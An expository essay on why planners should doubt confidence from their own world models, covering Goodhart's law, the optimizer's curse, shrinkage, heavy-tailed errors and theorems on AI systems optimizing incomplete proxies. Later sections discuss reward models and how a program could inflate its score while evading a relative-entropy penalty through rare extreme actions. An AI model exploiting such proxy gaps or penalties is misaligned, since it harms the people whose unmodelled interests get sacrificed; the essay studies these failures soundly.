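# Why a Planner Should Doubt Its Confidence in Its Own World Model: Goodhart Effects and Omitted Variables

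## What a planner's confidence in a plan means

A planner is a person or program that uses a model of the world to predict how each available plan would turn out, then chooses the plan with the best prediction. Engineers, central banks and chess programs all plan this way. The choice can be wrong even when the planner calculates correctly, because the model may be noisy, may leave out things that matter, or may fail under conditions that nobody has observed. Comparing many plans can make this worse, because the plan with the best prediction tends to be one whose value the model overstates. Statisticians, economists, decision theorists and computer scientists have all studied these failures, often under the name of Goodhart's law, and their results bear on how far a planner should believe its own forecast of success.

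Suppose a water company asks a planning program how to clear an algal bloom from a reservoir. The program proposes a dose of copper sulphate and gives the plan a 97% chance of success, where success means that the algae fall below a set level within thirty days. That figure applies to the reservoir as the model represents it. If the sensor readings are right, these algae respond to copper as earlier ones did, and nothing outside the model intervenes, then about 97 in a hundred such treatments would work. The program has computed P(success | plan, model), but people usually leave out the dependence on the model when they report the number to the company's board.

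Some terms will keep the two readings of the number apart. A *world model* is the planner's representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions. A *plan* is a course of action, possibly with branches ("if the count is still high after ten days, dose again"). To score a plan π, the planner takes each state s that the world might be in, looks up the outcome π(s) that the plan would produce there, and weights the value u of that outcome by the probability of the state. The sum is the plan's *expected value*:

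V̂(π) = Σ P(s) · u(π(s))

The hat marks a value computed from the model. The true value V(π) is the same sum computed with the real probabilities and outcomes. When u is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the sum is the probability of success.

*Confidence within the model* is the probability or expected value that the planner calculates by assuming its world model is true. The program's 97% is an example. *Overall confidence* is the probability of success after accounting for the chance that the model is wrong. A model or set of models is *misspecified* if it does not include the true process.

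Careful reasoning inside the model does not close the gap between the two kinds of confidence. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, stresses that the standard theory of rational choice requires only that a person's judgements be consistent with one another, and leaves their accuracy "entirely hanging in the air". In his example, a roulette player who feels lucky meets this requirement if she bets consistently, even though her probabilities differ from the wheel's true odds.

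### Small worlds and the grand world

The theory Binmore has in mind comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) describes a decision in terms of a set of states, a set of consequences, and acts that assign a consequence to every state. Gaifman and Liu (2017) retell his example in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to inspect it.

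Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a rotten egg is 3%, each egg in the finished omelet is worth one unit, a ruined omelet is worth nothing, and washing the saucer subtracts a tenth of a unit. Breaking the egg into the bowl is 97% likely to succeed and has an expected value of 0.97 × 6 = 5.82. Throwing the egg away is worth 5. Breaking it into the saucer is worth 0.97 × 5.9 + 0.03 × 4.9 = 5.87, which makes it narrowly the best choice. The bowl would be best if the chance of a rotten egg were below 2%, so a cook who believes the chance is 1% when it is 3% will wrongly choose the bowl even if his arithmetic is correct.

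This model has only two states and leaves out the price of eggs and a guest's allergy. Savage called the complete description of the world the "grand world" and the simplified one in which people actually decide a "small world". According to Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, each state in the grand world would have to specify everything about the world's past, present and future, and each consequence everything that might happen to the person deciding. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his principle on that scale. He wrote that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way, and that one must confine attention to "so small a world" that the principle can be applied.

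Kim argues that people have no beliefs or desires about complete descriptions because they cannot grasp them. Extra memory would not help, since a person could store the description and still not know what to think of it. Kim's argument concerns human minds, but a machine with a far larger memory would still need a probability for each complete history of the world, and no body of data supplies one. Savage's remark about chess is compatible with Binmore's view that a game is a small world almost by definition. The rules of chess settle what can happen on the board, so a model of the game need omit nothing, but no player can work through all the lines of play. The failures discussed here are those that remain when the calculation is right.

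Every usable model is therefore a small world, so the incompleteness of a plan's model is not in itself an objection to the plan. Many omissions are harmless. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage’s Theorem under changing awareness*, mentions a cook who ignores the result of a coin toss because nothing in the kitchen depends on it. A planner needs a test for which omissions matter to the choice.

Kim considers a model detailed enough if no refinement would change the decision, where refining a model means adding a question that it did not include. In his example, Carl has come into a small inheritance. He can spend it on snorkelling in the Maldives, or invest it for a chance at the larger sum that a trip to Mount Everest costs. Kim gives no figures, so suppose that Carl values Everest at 100, the Maldives at 50 and staying at home at 0, and that the investment has a 60% chance of paying off. Investing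 is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so he invests. If he then asks whether the stock market will boom, the 60% might split into a 40% chance of a payoff with a boom and a 20% chance of a payoff without one. The total is still 60%, so he still invests. But suppose he also considers the weather on the mountain. His value of 100 assumed that he would reach the summit, which he will do only in good weather. In bad weather the trip is worth only 40 to him. If good and bad weather are equally likely, Everest is worth 70 and investing is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42. That is less than the 50 he places on the Maldives, so he should go snorkelling.

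Kim defines a weak and a strong form of this stability. Weak stability requires the ranking of the acts to stay the same under every refinement. Strong stability requires the values to stay the same too, so the value of each coarse consequence must equal the average value of the finer consequences inside it. If Carl had valued the trip without the summit at 80, Everest would be worth 90 and investing 54. He would still be right to invest, but wrong about how good a bet it was. A planner needs only weak stability to choose soundly, but it needs strong stability for a confidence of "97%" to be sound.

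The same point holds for any two plans. Suppose that A scores higher than B in the model, and write e(π) = V̂(π) − V(π) for the amount by which the model overstates a plan. Then A really is the better plan exactly when

e(A) − e(B) < V̂(A) − V̂(B).

An omission that inflates every plan's score equally leaves the choice unchanged, however large it is, but one that affects only a single plan's score can reverse the choice once the error exceeds the gap between the scores.

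Savage hoped to avoid such reversals. In his ideal, whatever a decision maker does not consider explicitly is already implicit in the values, so considering it explicitly cannot change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects that ideal, calls such changes of choice "a fact of life", and recommends enlarging the model over time. Carl's case favours the second view, because he could hardly have averaged over weather he had not thought of. But if he had the satisfaction ratings of a thousand earlier climbers, their mean would include the effect of bad weather even if nobody had recorded it. Many models trained on data compensate for missing variables in this way. However, the mean reflects the weather on the trips those climbers took, in the seasons when they took them, and that weather may be wrong for a planner choosing a trip unlike theirs.

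### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated a general form of this worry in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish a *goal*, which is what the decision maker wants, from a *proxy*, which he can observe or compute and therefore optimizes instead. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relation between the two collapse. They describe four mechanisms by which this happens.

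| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score's favour | The applicant with the best test result was probably also lucky that day |
| Extremal | Selection reaches conditions in which the known relation no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking storm damage |
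| Causal | The decision maker's own action changes the relation | Many windmills in one place slow the wind that made the place attractive |
| Adversarial | Other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The regressional and extremal variants require only selection among existing options, whereas the causal variant requires an intervention and the adversarial variant requires another agent. They often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest-scoring options. They classify the effects and give simple mathematical models, but do not estimate how large each effect is or how often it occurs, so their paper shows where a proxy can fail without establishing that a given planner's proxy has failed.

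A planner also relies on a measure, because it cannot observe the real value V of a plan before carrying it out. It ranks plans by V̂, the value its model predicts, which is related to V as a test score is to ability. Searching for the best plan applies the pressure that Goodhart's sentence describes. If the program at the reservoir compares ten thousand dosing schedules, it picks the one with the highest V̂, and any of the four mechanisms may have put that schedule first. The sensor readings may have erred in its favour. It may call for a stronger dose than anyone has tried. Stirring in the copper may push the algae away from where the company takes its samples, so that the count falls but the bloom remains. Or a supplier who knows how the program scores products may have written his data sheet to raise his product's score.

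A model that has predicted well in the past may still be wrong about the plan a planner chooses. If its record comes from schedules that engineers chose by habit, that record is evidence about V̂ only where nobody was searching for high values of V̂.

### Wrong goals and wrong world models

A planner can fail because its goal is wrong or because its world model is wrong, and these are different failures. People often illustrate Goodhart's law with the first kind, as when a manager rewards the wrong thing and gets it. As Kim notes, Savage's framework separates beliefs about states from desires about consequences, and the two appear separately in the formula for expected value. A wrong goal is a fault in u, while a wrong world model is a fault in P or in the outcomes π(s) that the planner expects.

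Suppose that the proposed dose would kill most of the trout in the reservoir. One program models the trout and predicts that four in five will die, but gives their deaths no weight. A second program has no trout in its model. Both recommend the same dose with the same 97% confidence, so an engineer can't tell them apart by their recommendations. The engineer can tell them apart by asking how many trout will survive, because only the first program can produce a number. To fix the problem, the first program needs a new weight in its value function, while the second needs a new variable and data on how copper affects fish. Making the first program doubt its world model wouldn't save the trout, because its forecast is already correct.

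The separation is less clean than it looks in the formula. Ideally, according to Dietrich, outcomes capture everything that ultimately matters and states capture everything that influences the outcomes of actions. A value function can weigh only what the list of outcomes distinguishes, so a program whose outcomes leave out trout cannot take them into account, whatever its builders wanted it to value. Trout are then an *omitted variable* that affects the value of the outcome, and to an observer this gap in the model looks like callousness. Water hardness is an omitted variable that affects the outcome itself. Nobody minds hard water for its own sake, but it can weaken the copper, and a program that ignores it will be wrong about what happens to the algae.

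An omitted variable differs from an error in something the model contains. For example, the program may have the wrong number for the level of phosphate in the water because a sensor drifts. An omitted variable also differs from an *omitted possibility*, which is an event or state of the world that the model does not list. Dietrich illustrates omitted possibilities with an official who decides where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The official's model is not exhaustive if he has not thought of a tsunami at all. If he has thought of one, but only as a single event, without asking which side of the island it would come from, his model is coarse.

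In the coarse model, the true state still lies inside one of the listed states and shares in its probability, but the official has lost a distinction. Such a model can be correct as far as it goes, just as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is not false for leaving out the hour. In the non-exhaustive model, the true state lies inside none of the listed states, and their probabilities already add up to one, which leaves none for the tsunami. Someone could blur the line by calling "tsunami or no tsunami" a variable that the official left out, so it helps to ask whether his states leave the wave open or exclude it. The states "demand high" and "demand low" leave it open, while a list on which the plant runs safely in every state excludes it. The official may have set the wave aside on purpose, or he may have been unaware of it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson take being unaware to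 mean that he could not have factored the wave into the decision without further evidence or reflection.

A reader cannot tell from a bare 97% which of these faults, if any, lies behind it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) applies Savage's distinction to decisions that people make with the help of AI. It uses *risk* only when all future states and their consequences are known, *ambiguity* when the probabilities are unknown but knowable, and *uncertainty* when the problem itself is ill-defined. A planner that prints a single percentage presents its problem as one of risk, even if it is one of ambiguity or uncertainty. The difference affects how the company can improve the figure. A second phosphate sensor will correct a drifting one, and a cheap test will measure the water's hardness once somebody thinks to check it. But the company does not know what to measure for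 an event that nobody has listed.

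## Picking the best-looking plan from many

Random error in a model's scores is a milder fault than a missing event, but it can still badly mislead a planner that searches widely. Suppose the water company's program overrates some dosing schedules and underrates others, but its errors average zero for any given schedule. Its scores are then *unbiased* estimates of what the schedules are worth. But the program recommends only the schedule with the highest score, and a schedule often reaches the top partly because the program has overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that anyone who picks the highest score and takes it at face value will be disappointed on average.

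Smith and Winkler credit the idea to earlier work, including a 1974 finance paper by Brown and a 1984 management paper by Harrison and March, who wrote of "postdecision surprise". Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, retells Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and the planner's estimate of each comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a planner who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The highest estimate averages 1.54 with ten options, about 2.51 with 100, and about 3.24 with 1,000. An approximation by Chen and Tyler (1999) gives 2.49 for 100 options and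 3.22 for 1,000.

These figures are in standard deviations of the error, so they apply to other scales. If a thousand dosing schedules each have an 80% chance of clearing the algae, and the errors in the program's estimates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best-looking schedule will have an estimated chance of about 80 + 3.24 × 5 = 96%.

The proof is short. Call the plan with the highest score k and the plan that is really best b. Then

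V̂(k) − V(k) ≥ V̂(k) − V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b).

The first inequality holds because b is worth at least as much as k, and the second because k scores at least as high as b. The right-hand side is the error in the score of one fixed plan, and that error averages zero. So the left-hand side, which is how much the model overstates the chosen plan's value, averages zero or more. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), it averages exactly zero only if the planner is sure to pick the best plan. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent of one another.

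The overstatement depends on how far apart the options' true values are. It is largest when all the options are equally good, because errors alone then determine which ranks first. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart, again with errors of standard deviation 1. When Δ is 1, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time and overstates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation mistake.) When Δ is 3, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.07.

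The curse is also weaker when the plans share errors. Suppose two plans are equally good, and the model is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one plan is overrated. If the errors always match, the chance is 50%, and the chosen plan's score is right on average. An oil company comparing several ways to develop one field is close to the second case, since every option depends on the same estimate of how much oil there is. Comparing more options doesn't make that estimate worse, though it may already be far off.

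A single plan with branches can also suffer from the curse. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes a decision tree in which chance first selects one of several situations, and the planner then takes whichever of two options looks better. If the two are equally good and the errors in the planner's estimates are independent with standard deviation 1, the planner overstates the value of each situation by 0.56 on average. Averaging over the situations doesn't remove this bias, so the planner overstates the value of the whole tree by the same amount.

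### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and to combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a *prior*, a description of how good such plans usually are. Suppose that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that the model adds independent normal errors with variance σ². The best estimate of what a plan is worth is then

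m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (V̂ − m).

The fraction in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls each score toward the prior mean. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The noisier the scores are compared with the real differences between plans, the more they shrink.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans. The prior mean is 0, and the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest score averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. The shrinkage fraction is one half, so the true value of that plan averages 1.77. The same calculation works for fewer or more plans.

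| Plans compared | Average highest score | Average true value of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the planner would choose the same new plan with or without the correction. But the correction can change whether the planner should act on that plan. Suppose the company's *default plan*, the treatment it has used for years, is known to be worth 2. The best of 100 new plans seems better at 3.55, but shrinkage lowers its estimated value to 1.77, so the company should keep the default plan.

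If the planner chooses by the shrunken values, and its prior and its account of the errors are right, the average disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that a plan's shrunken value is its average true value given all the scores, so it is correct on average for whichever plan the planner chooses using those scores. The same argument shows that choosing by the shrunken values does at least as well on average as choosing by the raw scores.

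Both guarantees fail if the planner is wrong about its own errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 but the planner takes it to be 1. The scores now have a variance of 5, and the highest of 100 averages 5.61. The planner halves this to 2.80, but it should have multiplied by 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, because the plan is worth only a fifth of its score on average, or 1.12. The corrected figure is too high by 1.68, almost as large an error as the uncorrected score had in the earlier case. The company would now give up a default worth 2 for a plan worth 1.12.

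A planner might notice that its scores are more spread out than it expected. From that spread it could estimate the sum τ² + σ², but not how much of the sum comes from real differences and how much from noise. A variance of 5 could also come from true values with a variance of 4 and errors with a variance of 1. In that case, a plan with the same score of 5.61 would be worth about 4.5. To tell these cases apart, the planner needs separate evidence about its errors, such as a record of past predictions and how they turned out.

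Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty when he asks of the Bayesian method, "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions it requires. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, complained that the adjusted values are only a new batch of estimates. I think that complaint goes too far as a general verdict, 

because a planner with a good record of its past errors really does remove the bias. It is fair to a planner that has only guessed at them.

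Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, coined *Goodhart's Curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. A powerful search for high values of a proxy tends to find places where the proxy exceeds the true value. The same problem affects the correction, because if the planner underestimates its error for some plans, it shrinks their scores too little, and a wide search will favour those plans.

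A planner doesn't need a prior if it has two independent estimates of every plan. It chooses a plan using one set of estimates and reports that plan's value from the other. Because the second set played no part in the choice, its errors still average zero for the chosen plan. Double Q-learning, a method for programs that learn by trial and error, uses the same technique. Each set uses only part of the data, however, so the planner chooses less well or values its choice less precisely. The two sets of errors won't be independent if the water company merely reruns its program with fresh random numbers, because both runs will contain the same wrong figure for the strength of the copper.

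### Whether the highest score is still the best choice

One could argue that the planner should still pick the highest-scoring plan, since a plan that falls short of its score may still be better than a random one. Gelman similarly says that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate, not in bad decisions. In the table above, a random plan is worth 0 on average, while the best-looking of 1,000 is worth 2.29. Searching longer therefore finds better plans, even though it also makes the planner more overconfident.

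The reply assumes that the model is about equally accurate for every plan. Another reader of the LessWrong essay gives a counterexample with boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is almost exact. Nine other boxes contain 45 coins each, but dice throws have shifted their labels up or down by as much as 19 coins, and the highest of these labels is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets about five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 contains.

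When some plans' scores have larger errors than others, picking the highest score can be worse than picking at random, even if every score is unbiased. Suppose a default plan is known to be worth 10, and ten untried plans are each worth 0 but have scores with an error of standard deviation 20. Each untried plan has a 31% chance of scoring above 10, so there is a 97.5% chance that at least one does. A planner that picks the highest score gets 0.25 on average, while one that picks at random among all eleven gets 0.91.

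Shrinkage solves the problem here if the planner knows which scores are noisy. If it knew that untried plans average 0 with a standard deviation of 5, it would multiply their scores by 25/(25 + 400), or 1/17. An untried plan would then need a score above 170 to beat the default.

The reply also assumes that the errors have nothing to do with how good the plans are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between them, with everything normal and centred on zero. A plan chosen for a high score s is then worth, on average, about

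(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · s.

When c is zero, this is the ordinary shrinkage fraction. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the true values vary more than the errors, higher scores keep leading to better plans regardless of the covariance. They call this case "benign", although the correlation between score and value among the top plans still falls toward zero.

If the errors vary more than the true values, the fraction can be negative. Take a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so the model tends to overrate bad plans. As in the first example of shrinkage, the scores have a variance of 2 and the best of 100 averages 3.55. The chosen plan was worth 1.77 in that example, but here it is worth −0.89, which is worse than a random choice. The scores look the same in both cases, so the planner can't tell from them which case it is in. A dosing model that ignores side effects could err this way if the schedules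 that kill the most algae also do the most damage.

### Errors with heavy tails

Even when errors are independent of value and typically the same size for every plan, a few may be enormous. The *tail* of a distribution is the probability of extreme values. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, this probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the values become more extreme. Wealth is distributed this way, but human height is not.

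In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider scores that are the sum of a true value and an independent error. They keep only the options that score above a threshold and raise the threshold without limit. If the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal tail does, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options also rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true values have a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value approaches what it was before any selection. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although under their assumptions the planner ends up no worse than if it had not optimized.

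The difference comes from how a very high score usually arises. With normal errors, it is usually the sum of a fairly large error and a fairly large true value, because an extreme amount of either is so rare. With heavy-tailed errors, it more likely comes from one huge error, so the score gives almost no information about how good the plan is.

In an invented example, plans' true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model scores most plans exactly, but each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gross error that adds a random amount, up to 1,000, to its score. A planner choosing among ten plans rarely encounters such an error, and the true value of its choice averages about 1.5. With 100 plans the average rises to 2.3. With 1,000 it falls to 1.2, because the search now usually includes at least one error, and with 10,000 it is close to 0. These errors have an upper limit,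 so they are not strictly heavy-tailed, but they have the same effect in a search of this size.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds the same rise and fall when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Past a certain point, options with higher scores are worse on average. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same threshold, and the larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. So among the options that pass a high threshold, the worse ones tend to have higher scores. As the threshold keeps rising, the average value of the options that pass falls back to what it was before any selection.

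Even a high overall correlation between score and value offers limited protection. In this setting, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The result reverses if the true values have the heavier tail, because extreme scores then mostly belong to plans whose true values are extreme, which makes the score an excellent guide.

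Heavy-tailed errors do more damage when they also depend on the true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the value of the chosen option falls to its minimum as the score rises. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a program picks a rule for recommending content to a user, using a model that underestimates how strongly past content shapes the user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate rules, the correlation between score and value was 0.8. The best rule had a value of 56,539, but the rule with the highest score had a value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

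Few people have tested whether a given model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. They sampled tens of thousands of texts and also searched directly for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one of the samples was ambiguous. This is reassuring about those two models, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the scores, not the errors. Their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of the true values, and they think this is probably not the case in practice.

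Their paper also casts doubt on a common safeguard. Developers often penalize a program for departing from its earlier behaviour, using *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With heavy-tailed scores, a program can raise its average score by any amount with almost no penalty, by behaving as before nearly all the time and very rarely doing something with an enormous score. An action with a score of a hundred million adds 100 to the average even if the program takes it only one time in a million.

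### Optimized portfolios

Investing is a well-studied example. In the standard *mean-variance* method, an investor estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then computes the mix with the best balance of return and risk. If the investor overestimates an asset's return or underestimates its risk, the computation puts more money into it. Portfolio specialist Richard Michaud called this "error maximization" in 1989.

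The errors are large because returns vary so much. Suppose 100 shares all have a true average return of 8% a year, and their yearly returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. After 25 years of data, each estimated average has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 points. The best-looking share will seem to return about 8 + 2.51 × 4 = 18% a year.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested whether optimized portfolios do better than equally weighted ones despite such errors. They compared 14 models, including several designed to reduce estimation error, with equal weights on seven datasets, and judged each portfolio on data not used to choose it. No model was consistently better than equal weights on return relative to risk, on the certain return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or on the amount of trading.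 They concluded that estimation error more than cancelled the gain from optimal diversification. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison and found that equal weights were still hard to beat.

Several of the 14 models already included corrections for estimation error, yet an investor choosing among them in advance had no dependable way to beat equal weighting, which ignores the data. Some models may still have won on some datasets. Equal weighting is also a sensible plan, because it spreads the risk over every asset, so failing to consistently beat it does not mean that the optimized portfolios did worse than chance.

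## Variables left out of the model

The scoring errors discussed so far were mostly random, and a planner with a good record of them could correct for them on average. Omitting a variable causes a different kind of error, which can grow as the planner searches for higher scores. The score doesn't include a plan's effects on that variable, so the search can push the variable to increasingly extreme values.

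The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), an Edge.org comment on Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, which dismissed fears of machines taking over as mythology. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, Russell wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

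Suppose the water company has 100 hours of staff time a week to divide between treating algae and checking the dam for cracks, and its planning program scores only the algae. Each hour moved from the dam to the algae raises the score, if only slightly, and the lost hour at the dam doesn't lower it, so the program keeps moving hours until nobody checks the dam. If the score gave dam checks even a modest value, the program would stop once another hour on the algae was worth less than an hour at the dam.

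### A model with a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the argument into a mathematical model. A person relies on a robot to change the world for her. The state s of the world is a list of L numbers, called *attributes*, and her utility U(s) rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so a cost function C(s) also rises with each attribute, and the robot can reach only states where C(s) ≤ 0. The robot's objective is a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot moves the world through feasible states toward the highest value of the proxy.

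Economists study a similar conflict between employers and workers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points to their work on designing incentives for workers whose actions the employer can observe only imperfectly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot's process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not yet have been at its highest value. The proof does not use the person's utility, so the theorem alone does not show any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may even be optimal.

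Their example of harm is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers build a proxy from revenue and engagement alone.

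To put numbers on this, suppose that each attribute has a floor of zero and that the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), in the order just given. If the robot raises revenue and engagement together and lowers the other two together, the site passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
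| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early on, raising the proxy also raises true utility. Because the budget limits the sum of the squares, raising revenue slightly from 1 lowers diversity by only about a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and true utility reaches 20, the most that this budget allows. At (7, 7, 1, 1) each further gain in revenue lowers diversity by about seven times as much, but the robot continues because the proxy still rises. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and takes 2 from the attributes it omits. Designers who checked only the first half of this path would conclude that their proxy worked.

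Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually falls whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. Their numbers come from a hypothetical website.

The floor of zero limits the loss here. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition concerns the set of states that, ignoring the floors, are affordable and worth at least some level of utility u. If this set is *compact* for every u, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges, then going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in this case, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse, that if the set is not compact for some u, the result fails for some incomplete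 proxy.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows how the floor affects the outcome. Utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, with a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. If y has a floor of zero, the planner ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0, for a utility of 4.25. If the floor is −10, x ends at 4.32 and utility is −5.68. Lowering the floor therefore leads the planner to give up 10 units of y for 0.07 units of x, and a floor of −100 would make the trade even worse.

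Such losses usually come from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, they occur if each attribute yields less and less utility per unit of resources as it grows, with the yield tending to zero. The first improvements in revenue may be worth the loss of diversity, but the later ones are not.

### When the variable is missing from the world model

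The theorems concern an incomplete goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot could predict the fall in well-being perfectly and still cause it, like the program that forecast the trout deaths but gave them no weight. A planner whose world model omits well-being can cause the same fall. The proof of Theorem 1 needs only a score that does not fall when the omitted attribute falls, and a way to turn that fall into a higher score. Both conditions can hold when the planner has no variable for the attribute.

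Suppose the website fits a model of overall value to past surveys, all taken when diversity and well-being were each at 7. The model has variables for revenue and engagement only. The fitted formula is revenue plus engagement plus 14, which matches every survey exactly. The planner then uses the model to search for a better ranking of content. The model predicts a value of 16 at the start, 24 at (5, 5, 5, 5) and 28.1 at the end of the path, while the true values are 16, 20 and 14.1, so its overstatement grows from 0 to 4 to 14.

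The planner's confidence also grows along the path, even though success becomes less likely with every step beyond the midpoint. Suppose success means a value of at least 16, and chance events shift the outcome by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 3. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the planner is 99.6% confident of success, and the true chance is 91%. At the end of the path, its confidence is above 99.99%, but the true chance is 27%.

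Checking the plan against a second set of estimates would not help here, because estimates from the same kind of survey would contain the same constant of 14. Neth shows that uncertainty about the attributes does not rescue the planner either, since the results still hold if each attribute stands for an expected value. (One restriction is that utility must then depend only on those expected values, and not on how the attributes vary together.)

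Omitting diversity from the model makes the planner less dangerous in one respect, because it cannot deliberately take resources from a variable its model lacks. It can only pick plans that its model predicts will raise revenue or engagement. If its data show that sensational posts bring in revenue, it will find the harmful trade-off without representing it as one. But if the model has instead learned from the old surveys that revenue and engagement never exceed 1, it will predict no gain from any new ranking, and the site will stay as it is until somebody experiments and records a higher figure.

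### When an omission does harm

An omitted variable does this kind of harm only when three conditions hold, any of which can fail: high-scoring plans push the variable in a bad direction, the variable has room to move, and the outcome depends on it.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the shared budget links the variables. Suppose instead that revenue and engagement have their own budget, with squares adding up to at most 50, and that diversity and well-being draw on nothing the planner can use. The planner raises revenue and engagement to 5 each and gains nothing by lowering the other two. If diversity and well-being stay at 7, true utility rises from 16 to 24. A link can even be helpful, as when a company repairs leaking pipes to save water and also saves the electricity used to pump it. Even without a harmful link, though, a planner that is indifferent to a variable may still damage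 it when choosing between two plans with equal scores.

Neth observes that a planner may be unable to push an omitted variable to its lowest value if much of the variable's change has causes outside the planner's control. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on this, since outside changes could just as well create conditions in which the proxy is no longer a good guide.

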